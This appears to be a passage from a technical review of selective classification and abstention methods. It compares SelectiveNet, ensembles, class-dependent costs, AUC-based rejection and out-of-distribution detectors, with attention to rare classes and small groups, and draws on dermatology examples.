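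Feng and colleagues argue that these models had looked better than a plain threshold in earlier work because their special training produced a better classifier. With no abstention, the plain network classified 85.68% of the ImageNet100 test images correctly, compared with 86.23% for SelectiveNet, 86.40% for Self-Adaptive Training and 86.51% for Deep Gamblers. These gains are small, and the Deep Gamblers figure has a standard deviation of 0.52 points. However, *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the explanation, reporting gains of 0.6 to 1.0 points for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on two datasets.

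Feng and colleagues also argue that a selection head adds a second way to fail, because its parameters can generalise badly even when the classifier's do not. They show test images that SelectiveNet accepted although its classifier was unsure and wrong, and others that it rejected although the classifier was confident and right.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shortage of hard training images. The selection head learns which images are hard from the classifier's losses on the training set, but a large network can come close to 100% accuracy there, leaving the head almost no hard images to learn from.

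SelectiveNet also does badly at low coverage. On ImageNet100, it got 48.9% of its answers wrong with a coverage target of 20%, and 99% wrong with a target of 10%, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. Using softmax response to select answers from the same networks gave similar error rates (47.1% and 99%), so the classifier itself had failed. Feng and colleagues suspect that when the target is so low, the network can set g close to zero for most training images with little penalty and never learn from them.

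### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Feng and colleagues used a few image datasets. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), Pugnana, Perini and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. They tuned the settings for each main training method on each dataset and measured error rates on 100 random resamples of the test set. They split each dataset into training and test data only once, so the results do not show how much a different split would change them.

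Some datasets are much harder than others, so Pugnana and colleagues divided each error rate by that of a trivial classifier that always predicts the most common class. A value of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than the trivial classifier. On datasets with more than two classes, the averages were as follows:

| Method | 99% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, average softmax response | 0.182 | 0.117 |
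| One ordinary network, softmax response | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| SELE, a second network trained to rank inputs by risk | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| REG, a second network trained to predict the loss | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The same two methods led on two-class datasets, where Deep Gamblers and REG came last. REG and SELE each trained the classifier on half of the training data and kept the other half for the second network, which would explain their poor results at 99% coverage. But the split doesn't explain why REG's relative error did not fall as coverage dropped to 70%. This suggests that REG's score hardly distinguished errors from correct predictions.

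Most differences between methods were not statistically significant. At every coverage level, at least nine methods were statistically indistinguishable from the ten-network ensemble. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers each did significantly worse than the leaders at least once, but Self-Adaptive Training did not. Feng and colleagues advise training a selective model and then discarding its selector. The benchmark weakens the case for the first step, because an ordinary network with softmax response had the second-lowest average error of all 18 methods, ahead of every model trained that way.

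Pugnana and colleagues then set a maximum error rate and looked for the highest coverage. They applied Selection with Guaranteed Risk, the threshold search described earlier, to 16 of the methods. When the limit was a tenth of the trivial classifier's error rate, a cross-validated version of softmax response classified 55.8% of inputs on average, and the ensemble classified 48.1%. REG's coverage was about 40 percentage points below the best method's.

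Some methods exceeded the error limit. The ensemble's actual error rate averaged about a third of the permitted rate, but REG's averaged nearly three times the permitted rate, and that of a SelectiveNet variant ranked by softmax response averaged 1.84 times. Small calibration sets are probably part of the reason. The benchmark's breast ultrasound dataset leaves only 78 images for calibration, and even if the classifier got all 78 right, the algorithm could not certify an error rate below about 11%. The limit for that dataset was 2.7%, so any threshold the search returned had a bound above the limit.

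### Random noise and unfamiliar images

The benchmark's out-of-distribution test is more extreme. Pugnana and colleagues kept the thresholds chosen on ordinary images and gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixel values, for which the right coverage is zero.

No method rejected all the noise images on all 20 datasets. The ensemble with average softmax response answered 21.7% of them when its threshold was meant to answer 70% of ordinary images, and 70.1% when it was meant to answer 99%. An ensemble that abstained when the entropy of its outputs was high did better, answering 14.8% and 46.2% of the noise images at the same two targets. Results varied widely between datasets. Most methods rejected nearly all the noise on house-number photographs at the five lowest coverage targets, but most accepted nearly all of it on microscope images of kidney tissue at every target.

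A milder test used real photographs from other datasets. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 received images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, so any answer was wrong. At the 70% setting, the better ensemble answered 5.7% of them and the other ensemble about 6%, while every other method answered more than 8%. For networks trained on handwritten digits or house numbers, 11 of 16 methods answered fewer than 1% of the images from other datasets. REG was clearly the worst method here, although it was one of only two methods that rejected the noise on the tissue images.

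Pugnana and colleagues attribute the failures to where the inputs fall. All these methods are built for ambiguity rejection, so they abstain near the boundary between two classes, and an unfamiliar image far from any boundary gets a confident answer. The researchers propose adding a detector for novel inputs, which is a separate kind of component with its own problems. Softmax response also came out best overall in a larger comparison of confidence scores across several sources of failure, but that does not make it safe on unfamiliar inputs.

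### When a separate rejector can do better

There is a theoretical case for training a rejector when the predictor comes from a limited family. Geifman and El-Yaniv credit Corinna Cortes and colleagues with first proposing, in 2016, to learn the predictor and the rejector together. An invented example with one measurement shows why learning them together can help.

Suppose a predictor sees only the diameter of a skin lesion and can only apply one cut-off, calling everything larger malignant and everything smaller benign. Its confidence is the distance from the cut-off. Of 100 lesions:

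- 10 measure 1–2 mm, and half of them are malignant at every size in that range;
- 40 measure 3–5 mm, and all are benign;
- 50 measure 7–9 mm, and all are malignant.

The best cut-off is 6 mm, which misclassifies only the five tiny malignant lesions. These lie 4 to 5 mm from the cut-off, farther than any other lesion, so the predictor's confidence is highest on the lesions it misclassifies. Any confidence threshold that rejects them also rejects the other 90.

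If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention 0.2, answering everything gives a total loss of 5, and abstaining on everything gives 20. No combination of cut-off and confidence threshold gives a total below 5. A separate rejector that abstains on the 10 inputs below 2.5 mm gives a total of 10 × 0.2 = 2. This rejector is as simple as the predictor, but its threshold can differ from the predictor's cut-off.

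A more flexible predictor would not need a trained rejector. If it could learn that tiny lesions are malignant half the time, it would assign them a probability of 0.5, and Chow's rule would reject them. Deep networks are flexible enough to represent this, which may be why softmax response does so well against trained selectors. But the predictor also needs enough data to learn the probability. If the tiny lesions were 10 in 100,000 rather than 10 in 100, a trained rejector would face the same shortage of examples as the predictor.

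The 2026 paper by Mishra and colleagues makes an experimental case for the selection head. Their method, called SYNC, keeps SelectiveNet's three heads and adds one term to its loss:

μ × (g − s)², where s = (highest class probability)^γ

The term pulls the selection score towards softmax response during training, which gives the head a source of information besides the training losses. The developer chooses μ, the weight of the term, and γ, which controls how sharply the target for the selection score falls as confidence drops. With γ = 2, a softmax response of 0.8 becomes a target of 0.64. The term also pulls the classifier's probabilities towards the selection score.

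At 50% coverage, the error rates in per cent were:

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, softmax response | SYNC, own score | SYNC, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.38 | 4.18 | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.51 | 4.51 | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| Stanford Cars | 15.53 | 15.43 | 15.26 | 15.17 |

On ImageNet-100, the trained head beat softmax response from the same network by a wide margin, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' general conclusion. It also beat softmax response from SelectiveNet at every coverage level from 30% to 90%, but did worse at 20% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, softmax response still beat the trained head on the SYNC network at most coverage levels. On Stanford Cars, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

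There are reasons to wait for a replication of the SYNC results. Below full coverage, Mishra and colleagues compare SYNC only with SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, leaving out the ordinary classifier with a threshold, the ensemble and Self-Adaptive Training. Their Deep Gamblers model also looks faulty. With its own score, its error rate on ImageNet-100 fell only from 20.8% at full coverage to 18.9% at half coverage, whereas the version Feng and colleagues trained fell from 13.5% to 1.6%. Their ordinary classifier got 21.8% of ImageNet-100 images wrong, against 14.3% in Feng and colleagues' study. The two studies may have used different classes and training settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it is unclear whether SYNC would still help a stronger classifier.

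### Rare classes in these tests

ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so the main experiments in the SelectiveNet paper and in those criticizing it included no rare classes. The benchmark did include some. The smallest class in its skin-disease dataset makes up 1.1% of the images, with about 66 for training and 22 for testing. Even if a method answered all 22 correctly, its true error rate on that class could still be as high as 13%. The benchmark reports abstentions by class only for two-class datasets, where nearly all the methods tended to abstain more often on the smaller class.

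SelectiveNet's loss can leave the prediction head almost untrained on a rare class. With a target coverage of 90%, the network can set g to zero for a tenth of the training images without penalty, and that tenth can include every image of a hard class that makes up 1% of the data. Those images then train the shared layers through the auxiliary head but contribute almost nothing to the prediction head. If the selection head recognises new images of the class, the system abstains on them, which is safe but leaves those patients without an answer. If it doesn't, the system returns the undertrained head's prediction.

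With two training photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma, the second outcome seems more likely. The network can memorise both images and give them low selection scores, but still give a new photograph of the disease a high score because it looks like a basal cell carcinoma. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by taking a class with plenty of images, hiding all but a few during training, and counting how many of the hidden images the selection head accepts.

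## Rare classes and small groups in the training data

A single abstention threshold can cause two opposite problems for a class that makes up 1% or 2% of a system's training data. The system may abstain on most members of the class, or it may answer them confidently and wrongly, as it did with photograph 6.

Adding a novelty detector may not help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and asymmetric contrastive learning for out-of-distribution detection in long-tailed recognition*, found that such detectors get much worse when some training classes are rare. They suggest that the models struggle to tell inputs from rare classes apart from inputs from classes absent from training.

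### How much of the rare class gets an answer

Pugnana and colleagues looked for the first failure in the seven two-class datasets in their benchmark where the smaller class has at most a quarter of the examples. Their minority coefficient is the rare class's share of the accepted inputs divided by its share of all inputs. If the rare class makes up 10% of all inputs but 5% of the accepted ones, the coefficient is 0.5. Multiplying the coefficient by the coverage gives the share of the rare class that gets an answer. The last column shows this share for the two best and two worst methods.

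| Method | Coefficient at 99% coverage | Coefficient at 70% coverage | Rare-class inputs answered at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlugInAUC | 1.01 | 1.05 | about 74% |
| AUCross | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 70% |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.97 | 0.41 | about 29% |
| SelectiveNet | 0.95 | 0.38 | about 26% |

At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods had a coefficient below 0.50, so they answered less than about 35% of the rare class.

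An invented example shows how a confidence threshold does this. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, and a well-calibrated classifier gives each lesion a probability of malignancy. The scores of each class follow a bell curve, and the curves overlap so much that a random malignant lesion outscores a random benign one only 80% of the time. Because malignancy is rare, only about 11 malignant and 7 benign lesions score above 0.5. The classifier misses the other 89 malignant lesions and mislabels the 7 benign ones, so its error rate is 9.6%.

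The least confident predictions are those nearest 0.5. Since hardly any lesion scores above 0.5, these are the lesions with the highest scores. Abstaining on the 300 least confident predictions therefore removes 70 of the 100 malignant lesions, including the 11 that the classifier got right. The other 30 have low scores, so the system classifies them as benign with high confidence. Its error rate falls to 4.3% and its minority coefficient is 0.43, but it no longer identifies any malignant lesions.

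The coefficient measures only who gets an answer, not whether the answer is correct, so a system that called every lesion benign and never abstained would have a perfect coefficient of 1.

### How abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

A model can do badly on a small group even when the group's classes are common. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who matter most because they may be undiagnosed.

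The researchers formed one group for each combination of label and cue, trained ordinary classifiers and raised the threshold on softmax response. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The accuracy of the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, did not always follow:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
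| CelebA | hair colour in photographs | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung | support device | rises and falls |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of Christianity | rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence implies another | negation words | rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. These results come from older networks, including the 2018 language model BERT, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems, though the explanation for them is more general.

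The analysis by Jones and colleagues uses the margin, which equals the confidence when a prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is −τ or less, and abstains in between. Raising τ removes the predictions with margins closest to zero, both right and wrong. For two-class problems, they define confidence as ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the softmax response, so confidence is zero when p is 0.5.

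Suppose 900 of 1,000 X-rays come from a large group on which the classifier is 90% accurate, and 100 from a small group on which it is 40% accurate. In both groups the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.28 for the large group and at −0.25 for the small one.

| Threshold on softmax response | Large group, right / wrong | Small group, right / wrong | Overall accuracy | Small group's accuracy |
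|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (answers all) | 810 / 90 | 40 / 60 | 85.0% | 40% |
| 0.73 | 704 / 34 | 23 / 40 | 90.8% | 37% |
| 0.88 | 550 / 10 | 11 / 23 | 94.4% | 32% |

At the highest threshold, the system answers 62% of cases in the large group and 34% in the small group, and most of its answers for the small group are wrong. The small group's curve peaks on the wrong-answer side of zero and falls faster among the right answers, so each rise in the threshold removes a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

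Jones and colleagues prove that, when a group's margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts below 50%. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50%, but their margins were skewed towards confident errors, a case the proof does not cover.

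A group can also gain accuracy but still be disadvantaged. To measure this, Jones and colleagues kept the number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but drew them at random without regard to group. In the table's last row, this would give the small group about 26 right answers and 13 wrong ones, an accuracy of 67% instead of 32%. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing which answers are right, but the comparison shows that softmax response favoured the groups that were already doing well.

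### Equalising the groups during training

Because the problem starts with unequal accuracy before any abstention, Jones and colleagues tried to remove that inequality during training. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which computes each group's average training loss and reduces the largest. The developer then sets an ordinary confidence threshold on the resulting classifier. With these classifiers, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at roughly the rate of the random yardstick, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

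This training needs a group label for every training example but none for new inputs, so someone must know in advance which groups to protect. It is also likely to fail when a group is tiny, because equal training losses do not guarantee equal accuracy on new patients. Once a network has memorised the two photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma, that group's training loss is close to zero, and training shifts to other groups.

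### Costs that depend on the class

In *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) leave the classifier as it is and change the rule for abstaining. They aim for a low balanced error, which is the average of the error rates on accepted inputs in two groups, the common classes (the head) and the rare ones (the tail). Each group counts for half, however few images it has.

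Chow's rule is not optimal for this measure, because an error on a tail image counts more. Each error has a weight of 1/α, where α is the number of groups times the share of all inputs that belong to the image's group and get an answer. Suppose there are two groups, and the system answers head images that make up 72% of all inputs and tail images that make up 8%. Then α is 1.44 for the head and 0.16 for the tail, so an error has a weight of 0.69 on a head image and 6.25 on a tail image.

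Suppose a classifier gives a lesion a probability of 0.81 for basal cell carcinoma, a head class, and 0.19 for a tail class. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.80, the system answers "basal cell carcinoma". With the new costs, the expected loss is 0.19 × 6.25 = 1.19 for that answer and 0.81 × 0.69 = 0.56 for the tail class. The system therefore answers with the tail class, or abstains if the cost of abstaining is below 0.56.

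The cost of abstaining also varies by group. It is c + μ, where c is the same for every input and μ is an adjustment for the group. For a new image, the system averages the two groups' costs, weighted by the classifier's probability for each group, so it doesn't need the image's group label.

The difficulty is that α depends on which inputs the system accepts, which in turn depends on α. Narasimhan and colleagues find the values by trial:

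1. Train an ordinary classifier and pick a starting α and μ for each group.
2. Apply the rule to labelled held-out images and measure how much of each group it accepts.
3. Recompute α from those shares and return to step 2. The experiments used ten rounds.
4. Try other values of μ and keep the version with the lowest balanced error.

With two groups, only the difference between the two μ values needs tuning, and the experiments included just three settings. Over 25 rounds, a second version of the method increases the weight of the group with the higher error rate.

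The tests used versions of three image datasets with many rare classes, and the tail was every class with 20 or fewer training images. The table gives the area under the curve of the worse group's error rate against the rejection rate. This is roughly the group's average error over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 0.883 | 0.685 | 0.162 |
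| Chow's rule after group DRO | 0.333 | 0.211 | 0.117 |
| Class-dependent costs, second version | 0.321 | 0.213 | 0.113 |

Changing the costs worked about as well as retraining the classifier, and far better than plain Chow's rule. Chow's rule still had the lowest ordinary error rate, so protecting rare classes reduces overall accuracy somewhat.

The method needs only class labels, and it worked with 20 or fewer training images per tail class. But the held-out images came from test sets with equal numbers of every class, and the researchers reweighted them to imitate the rarity. On CIFAR-100, that left about 20 held-out images even for the rarest class. A developer who samples from real use would have far fewer. All the tail classes share one weight and one error rate, so the results do not rule out complete failure on a particular class. A higher cost also only multiplies the probability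 the classifier already gives the rare class. If that probability is 0.0001 for a Merkel cell carcinoma, a cost nine times higher makes no practical difference.

When there are only two classes and each is its own group, the rule reduces to one fixed confidence threshold per class, plus a cut-off for choosing between the classes.

### Abstaining in the middle of the ranking

PlugInAUC and AUCross, which had the best minority coefficients, come from *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022). Both are designed to raise the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. They are for two-class problems in which the order of the scores matters most, as in credit scoring. In the 1,000-lesion example, the AUC is 0.80.

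On average, then, a malignant lesion outranks 80% of the 900 benign ones, or 720. A malignant lesion with the 720th-lowest score or below must outrank fewer than 720, so removing it raises the AUC. The 720th-lowest score is therefore the upper bound. Likewise, an average of 80 of the 100 malignant lesions outrank each benign one. If at most 79 malignant lesions score at or above a benign lesion, it ranks worse than the average benign lesion, and removing it also raises the AUC. The lower bound is the score that 79 malignant lesions reach, here about the 605th-lowest. Between the two bounds, abstaining on a lesion of either class raises the AUC, so the system can apply the rule without knowing the diagnosis.

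To reach a chosen coverage, AUCross widens or narrows this band around its midpoint. At 70% coverage, it would abstain on roughly the 512th- to 812th-lowest scores, which include 30 of the 100 malignant lesions. This gives a minority coefficient of 1.0, compared with 0.43 for the confidence threshold. The proof does not cover widening the band beyond the two bounds.

This lowers accuracy. If the system still calls a lesion malignant only above 0.5, about 9.5% of its answers are wrong, compared with 4.3% with the confidence threshold. If the developer instead had it call every lesion above the band malignant, it would find 56 malignant lesions, miss 14 and raise 132 false alarms.

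The two methods differ in where they get the scores for estimating the bounds. PlugInAUC uses a labelled held-out set, which took 10% of the data in the experiments. AUCross divides the training data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. It computes the bounds from all these scores and then trains a final classifier on the full data. AUCross sets no data aside but has to train several classifiers, so Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend it for tabular data and PlugInAUC for images.

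On GiveMe, a credit dataset with 6.7% positive cases, reducing coverage from 99% to 75% lowered the AUC of an ordinary confidence threshold from 0.861 to 0.738. The same reduction raised the AUC of AUCross from 0.868 to 0.904. These results are consistent with the lesion example, since the ordinary threshold discards the high-scoring cases first.

Both methods need only class labels, but they need a fair number of positive cases. The most unbalanced dataset tested, with 1.8% positives, still had roughly 670 positive cases for training. AUCross stayed close to the target coverage on that dataset, but its AUC rose only from 0.616 at 99% coverage to 0.631 at 85% (chance is 0.5), which is less than the measurement error. With five positive cases and an AUC of 0.80, the lower bound would be the score that three of the five reach, so a single case would determine it.

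### Checking individual predictions for unfairness

Lenders and colleagues' 2025 rule-based rejector uses two confidence thresholds, one for predictions that look fair and one for those that look unfair. If a person belongs to a subgroup that the rules flag, the system compares the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a reference group, such as white men. For example, if 7 of 10 similar people in the reference group had a favourable outcome and 3 of 10 outside it did, the gap is 0.4. The system treats the prediction as unfair if the gap exceeds the developer's limit.

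The system returns fair predictions above their confidence threshold and abstains on those below it. It also abstains on confident but unfair predictions, so that a person can review them. It reverses predictions that are both unfair and uncertain, on the assumption that they are probably wrong. This is riskier than abstaining because it gives an automated answer in some of the most doubtful cases.

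Unlike group DRO, this method needs sensitive attributes such as race and sex for every new person, as well as two labelled validation sets.

Lenders and colleagues search for rules separately in each demographic group, so that large groups do not crowd out small ones. They then keep only statistically significant rules, and very small subgroups rarely have enough members for a rule to reach significance. Suppose 40% of comparable people outside a subgroup get an unfavourable prediction. If the validation data contain three members of the subgroup and all three get that prediction, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.4³, or 6.4%. This exceeds the usual 5% limit, so the rule would fail the test even if the classifier treated every member of the subgroup this way.

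## Detecting inputs of a kind never seen in training

Researchers call inputs outliers, or out-of-distribution inputs, when they come from a different source than the training data. A novelty detector is a separate component that measures how much an input differs from the training data and makes the system abstain when the difference passes a threshold. Pugnana and colleagues found that their classifiers answered many images of random noise, and proposed adding a novelty detector.

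### Distance from the training data

Many novelty detectors use the classifier's features, which are the numbers its last hidden layer computes for an image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, take the Mahalanobis distance as their main example. The developer computes the average features μ_c of each training class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary within a class. For a new image with features e, the score is:

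D = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, relative to the normal variation within a class.

A hypothetical network has two features and two equally common classes. Moles average (−2, 0) and basal cell carcinomas average (2, 0). Within each class, both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

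| New image | Features | Softmax response | Squared distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| B | 2, 6 | 0.9997 | 36 |
| C | 2, 1 | 0.9997 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 6 on D, the detector accepts about 95% of familiar images. It also accepts image A, for which the classifier gives the two classes about equal probability. It rejects image B, even though the classifier assigns it to one class with a probability of almost 1. Only the first feature separates the two classes, so an extreme value of the second greatly increases the distance without changing the softmax response.

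Image C passes both checks. A Merkel cell carcinoma could do the same if the network never learned a feature that distinguishes it from basal cell carcinoma. Li and colleagues show this in a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs are almost the same as those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

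To set the threshold, the developer scores held-out familiar images and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below. This requires no labels or outliers, but it only sets the share of familiar images that the detector blocks, at about 5%. The developer has to test the detector on outliers to learn what share of them it misses.

Other detectors use a density model and reject inputs with a low P(X). The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one bell-shaped cluster per class.

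### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on examples of outliers, in the hope that it will recognise other kinds too. For images from the known classes, the loss is the usual cross-entropy. For the outliers, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, about 0.11 each with nine classes. A threshold on the softmax response can then reject inputs with such flat predictions.

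*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) instead puts all the sample outliers into one extra class. These training images are labelled "abstain", whereas Deep Gamblers has no labelled examples for its extra output. Both methods apply an adjustable cut-off to the extra output's probability.

The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with 100,000 unlabelled images as outliers. The table gives the percentage of familiar images that each method rejects when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the test outliers.

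| Familiar images | Test outliers | Outlier exposure | One abstention class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of places | 17.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of places | 49.8 | 23.4 |

The figures for outlier exposure come from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain some of the gap. In the third row, the standard deviation across runs was 12 points, far more than the difference between the methods.

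How well the extra class works depends on which outliers it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but often failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Outlier exposure can also make a classifier worse at recognizing familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. In one experiment, it reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Accuracy could also fall on moles photographed at a foreign clinic, because outlier exposure trains the network to assign low confidence to anything unusual.

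### Rare skin conditions as outliers

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) tests this approach on a problem similar to the Merkel cell carcinoma example. The dataset has 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each make up about 80% of the dataset. The other 199 conditions have 3,130 cases between them, an average of 16 each, and some have only one.

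The system's task is to diagnose the common conditions and abstain on the rare ones. Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions so that none appeared in more than one part of the data:

| Part | Common conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

The system therefore has to recognise a rare test condition as rare without having seen any cases of it. This is harder than real use, where some patients with rare conditions would have one that was in the training set.

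The network has one output for each of the 26 common conditions and each of the 68 rare training conditions. Its hierarchical loss has two parts:

L = −log p(condition) + λ × [−log p(group)]

Here p(condition) is the probability of the correct condition, and p(group) is the total probability of all conditions in its group (common or rare). Suppose the network gives a rare training case a probability of 0.2 for the correct condition, 0.3 for the other rare conditions together and 0.5 for the common ones. The first part of the loss is 1.61 and the second is 0.69. Moving probability from the common conditions to any rare one lowers the second part, so the network also learns to distinguish rare conditions in general from common ones.

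For a new patient, the system adds up the 68 rare probabilities and abstains if the total exceeds a threshold. If basal cell carcinoma gets 0.30 and 60 rare conditions get 0.01 each, basal cell carcinoma is the most probable single diagnosis, but the rare total is 0.60, so the system abstains if the threshold is 0.50.

The main comparison used the same pretrained network for every method and averaged five training runs.

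| Method | Rare cases in training | AUC for detecting rare conditions | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | no | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Softmax response | no | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One abstention class | yes | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 0 | yes | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | yes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
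| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.5 | yes | 0.751 | 62.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | yes | 0.713 | 50.5% |

Splitting the abstention class into 68 classes raised the AUC by about 0.03. Adding the group term with λ = 0.1 raised it by another 0.01, about as much as it varied between runs. At λ = 1, the network classified only half of the common cases correctly and was worse than plain softmax response at detecting rare conditions.

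A single abstention class worked almost perfectly in some of Thulasidasan and colleagues' tests, where the outliers differed from the familiar images as much as places differ from animals and vehicles, but rare skin conditions look much more like common ones. The Mahalanobis distance did worst of the methods at λ = 0.1 or below, which Roy and colleagues attribute to a shortage of data. With 512 features, the covariance matrix has 262,144 entries, and some common conditions have too few cases to estimate it reliably.

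They also varied how many rare conditions the network saw in training:

| Rare conditions in training | Rare cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

Roy and colleagues expect further gains from more rare data because the AUC was still rising. But the last increase in rare data raised the AUC by only 0.007, which is less than the variation between runs. The experiment also increased the number of conditions and the number of cases together, so it cannot show which matters more.

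The hierarchical loss had a higher AUC than the single abstention class with all four kinds of pretraining tested, by 0.02 to 0.04. In three of the four, it reduced accuracy on the common conditions by 2 to 5 percentage points. The best system averaged five networks with two kinds of pretraining and reached an AUC of 0.830 and an accuracy of 76.3%. On rare conditions that can kill or cause permanent harm, its AUC was 0.892, based on 64 cases. For people with dark brown or black skin, its AUC was 0.943, but this is based on only 28 common and 18 rare cases.

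Even with an AUC of 0.830, the scores for common and rare conditions overlap a lot. A threshold that put 95% of one group, common or rare, on the correct side put 61.4% of the other group on the wrong side. To choose a threshold, Roy and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for every wrong diagnosis, including any answer on a rare condition, and 0.5 for abstaining on a common one. The total penalty was lowest when the system caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare conditions make up 44% of the test cases, twice their share of the full dataset. In ordinary use, the best threshold would probably make the system abstain less often and miss more rare cases.

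The study suggests that a developer with two photographs of Merkel cell carcinoma would do better to group them with hundreds of cases of other rare diseases than to add a ninth diagnosis for them. The network then only has to learn whether a lesion belongs to the rare group.

### Rejecting errors and rejecting outliers

A classifier may correctly label an input unlike its training data, such as an image of a mole from a new clinic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* therefore argues that researchers should judge monitors that detect such inputs by how many incorrect predictions they discard. Error predictors are designed to identify incorrect predictions directly, and developers train some of them on questions from domains absent from the original model's training data.

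If the new input belongs to an unseen category, every answer is wrong, but the softmax response may still be a poor guide. Suppose two lesions have these true probabilities:

| Lesion | Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | Unseen disease | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |

The classifier divides all the probability between the two diseases it knows, so lesion 1 gets 0.90 for basal cell carcinoma. A confidence threshold rejects lesion 2 first, but a system meant to catch unseen diseases should reject lesion 1 first. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some cases no threshold on the softmax response matches the best rule for catching an unseen class. If the probabilities are correct, the best rule for rejecting errors on familiar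 inputs is Chow's rule, which uses a threshold on the softmax response.

Their combined rule covers both tasks. Let p be the highest probability among the known classes, and let R be P_out(x)/P_in(x), the density of the input among outliers divided by its density among familiar inputs. The system abstains when:

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × R > c_in

The penalty is c_in for abstaining on a familiar input, c_out for answering an outlier, and 1 − c_in − c_out for answering a familiar input wrongly. If c_out = 0, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If c_in + c_out = 1, wrong answers on familiar inputs carry no penalty and the rule depends only on R.

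Take c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.4, so that a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 0.5.

| p | R | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.065 | answer |
| 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.115 | abstain |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.025 + 0.12 = 0.145 | abstain |

In the second row, neither term exceeds 0.1, but their sum does. A system with a separate threshold for each signal could miss this.

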